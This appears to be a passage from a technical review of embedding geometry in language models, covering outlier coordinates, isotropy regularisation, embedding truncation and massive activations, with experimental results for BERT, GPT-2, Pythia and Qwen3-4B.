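GPT-2 seemed less sensitive than BERT-base to losing a single coordinate, which raised its prediction loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, compared with 2.30 to 3.33 for BERT-base. But disabling six coordinates raised GPT-2's perplexity more than 300-fold. The interventions also differed in how completely they removed a coordinate. BERT normalises after each residual addition, so zeroing the normalisation weights removes the coordinate from the hidden state. The GPT-2 intervention zeroed only the feed-forward weights that write to the coordinate, which leaves whatever the embeddings and attention have put there. The comparison therefore can't show that autoregressive models depend less on their outliers.

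A later experiment kept one coordinate and discarded the rest. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned four bidirectional and four autoregressive models on five two-class tasks. They then classified each text by whether its highest-variance coordinate exceeded a threshold. The average loss relative to the full model was:

| Bidirectional | Loss | Autoregressive | Loss |
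|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6.1% | GPT-2 | 2.9% |
| BERT | 16.3% | Pythia-160M | 7.5% |
| DistilBERT | 19.1% | Pythia-410M | 11.4% |
| RoBERTa | 19.2% | Pythia-70M | 12.6% |

The autoregressive models lost less performance on average, but ALBERT lost less than three of them. GPT-2's result may reflect its extreme geometry, since its largest coordinate variance was about 3,500, compared with 5 in BERT. The highest-variance coordinate isn't always the most useful. On one question-answering task, BERT's performance fell 22% using only its largest outlier and 0.6% using only its fifth largest. A single direction can therefore be enough after fine-tuning on a two-class task, but this is weak evidence about how many directions a pretrained model needs for tasks it has not yet learned.

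There is still little evidence on how removing a direction during generation affects larger autoregressive models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the top principal component at layer 12 in a case study. The model then answered directly, without its usual response format, but the core content changed little. The second and third components mattered more than the first for drawing conclusions from the reasoning.

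### Training penalties on isotropy

The most direct test for language models comes from Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*. They added a term to the fine-tuning loss that pushes the hidden states to become more or less isotropic:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

A positive $\lambda$ encourages isotropy and a negative one discourages it. They define IsoScore* through several normalising steps, but working through the algebra reduces it to

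$$\text{IsoScore}^\star = \frac{\text{PR} - 1}{d - 1}$$

where PR is the participation ratio of the covariance matrix. (Their test cloud, with variances 10, 6, 4 and 4 and 764 ones, has a participation ratio of 666. The formula gives 0.87, and they report 0.86.) The penalty therefore acts on the participation ratio itself. Rudman and Eickhoff compute it on the tokens of all layers pooled together, and stabilise the covariance estimate with a larger sample of 250,000 tokens, because a small batch underestimates the ratio.

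One study fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks with five random seeds each. Raising isotropy tended to lower scores, and lowering it tended to raise them, most clearly on SQuAD (question answering), RTE and STS-B. The best setting for lowering isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in five. The average gain was about 0.35 points and the largest was 1.2.

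These gains are small, and some may come from extra tuning, since the researchers could choose among several values of $\lambda$ and of the stabilising parameter, neither of which ordinary fine-tuning has. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because the best $\lambda$ was negative even where the trend was weak. The TwoNN dimension of the first-token vectors on SST-2 also changed with the penalty, so the intervention affected both families of measure.

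Rudman and Eickhoff also tested an older penalty, which lowers the average cosine similarity between vectors. It moved the mean of the vectors towards the origin but left them almost as anisotropic as before. The last layers had IsoScore* values of 0.004 to 0.007, which correspond to participation ratios of about 4 to 6. Fine-tuning with this penalty usually gave worse performance than ordinary fine-tuning.

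Lower dimension probably helps here because fine-tuned models gather their vectors into a few class clusters, and a penalty that pushes the vectors to spread evenly works against this clustering. The experiment covers only bidirectional models during fine-tuning, and Rudman and Eickhoff note that isotropy throughout pretraining might have a different effect.

Boukhari provides a small test of that case. Adding a second training objective to a masked-word model raised its effective rank on most tasks, but linear classifiers on its frozen vectors did about as well as before (67.6% against 68.7% on SST-2, and 50.8% against 51.4% on MNLI). The one clear gain, from 59.8 to 63.1, was on MRPC, the only task where the effective rank did not rise. The added objective changes much besides dimension, and the classifiers used mean-pooled vectors, while the effective ranks were computed from max-pooled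 ones.

### Truncated embeddings

Users often shorten text embeddings to save storage. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (2026) cites studies in which randomly removing half of the coordinates had minimal effect on retrieval and classification. Unless truncation is heavy, embeddings also remain usable without Matryoshka training, which trains a model so that the first part of each vector can work by itself.

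Truncation lowers the ambient dimension but may not lower the effective dimension much. If a point cloud has an intrinsic dimension of 20, 384 of its 768 coordinates are normally more than enough to locate every point. The small loss in performance from truncation is therefore good evidence that the coordinates are redundant, but not that lowering the effective dimension is harmless.

The required number of dimensions may depend on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) studied models that take an instruction along with the text. Embeddings made with classification or clustering prompts had an intrinsic dimension more than 10 lower than those made with retrieval or sentence similarity prompts, and an IsoScore about ten times lower. Plausibly, this is because a classifier only has to separate a few classes, while retrieval has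 to tell each document from all the others. If so, heavy truncation should hurt retrieval first.

### Weakening massive activations

Weakening massive activations might show whether the entropy valley they cause matters for performance. Shi and colleagues zeroed some of the attention-input coordinates that normalisation amplifies most, starting from the layer where massive activations appear. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no further training, this raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 points, and the average from 64.4 to 64.9. The largest gain, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, was ten more correct answers out of 1,172.

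Shi and colleagues found that weakening attention sinks moderately worked better than eliminating them. But their mask changes what attention reads without shortening the long vector in the hidden state, so it probably leaves the entropy valley in place. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing the valley when they shrank massive activations by changing the normalisation, which had little effect on perplexity. This suggests an autoregressive model can predict text well without a valley. Running the same benchmarks on models with and without the valley would show whether this holds for other tasks.

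### Raising dimension, lowering it and removing directions

Raising the linear dimension has no consistent benefit. It helps when a fixed cosine similarity would otherwise depend on a few coordinates, and hurts when it amplifies noise for a classifier or breaks up clusters during fine-tuning. Lowering it barely reduces performance as long as the directions the task uses are kept, and brings small gains in fine-tuned bidirectional models. The effect on particular directions matters more than the total dimension. Removing two coordinates lowers BERT's performance by up to 44 points, yet a classifier can lose almost 500 low-variance directions with no visible effect.

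The evidence for a difference between bidirectional and autoregressive models is weak, because few experiments apply the same intervention to both. Whitening has been applied to both, and it changes the performance of BERT and LLaMA in the same direction on similarity tasks and on classification tasks. Nobody appears to have published Rudman and Eickhoff's experiment on autoregressive models, although their penalty could be applied to GPT-2 or Pythia with little change. The penalty would need to exclude the first token, because otherwise it would mostly act on the length of that token's vector.
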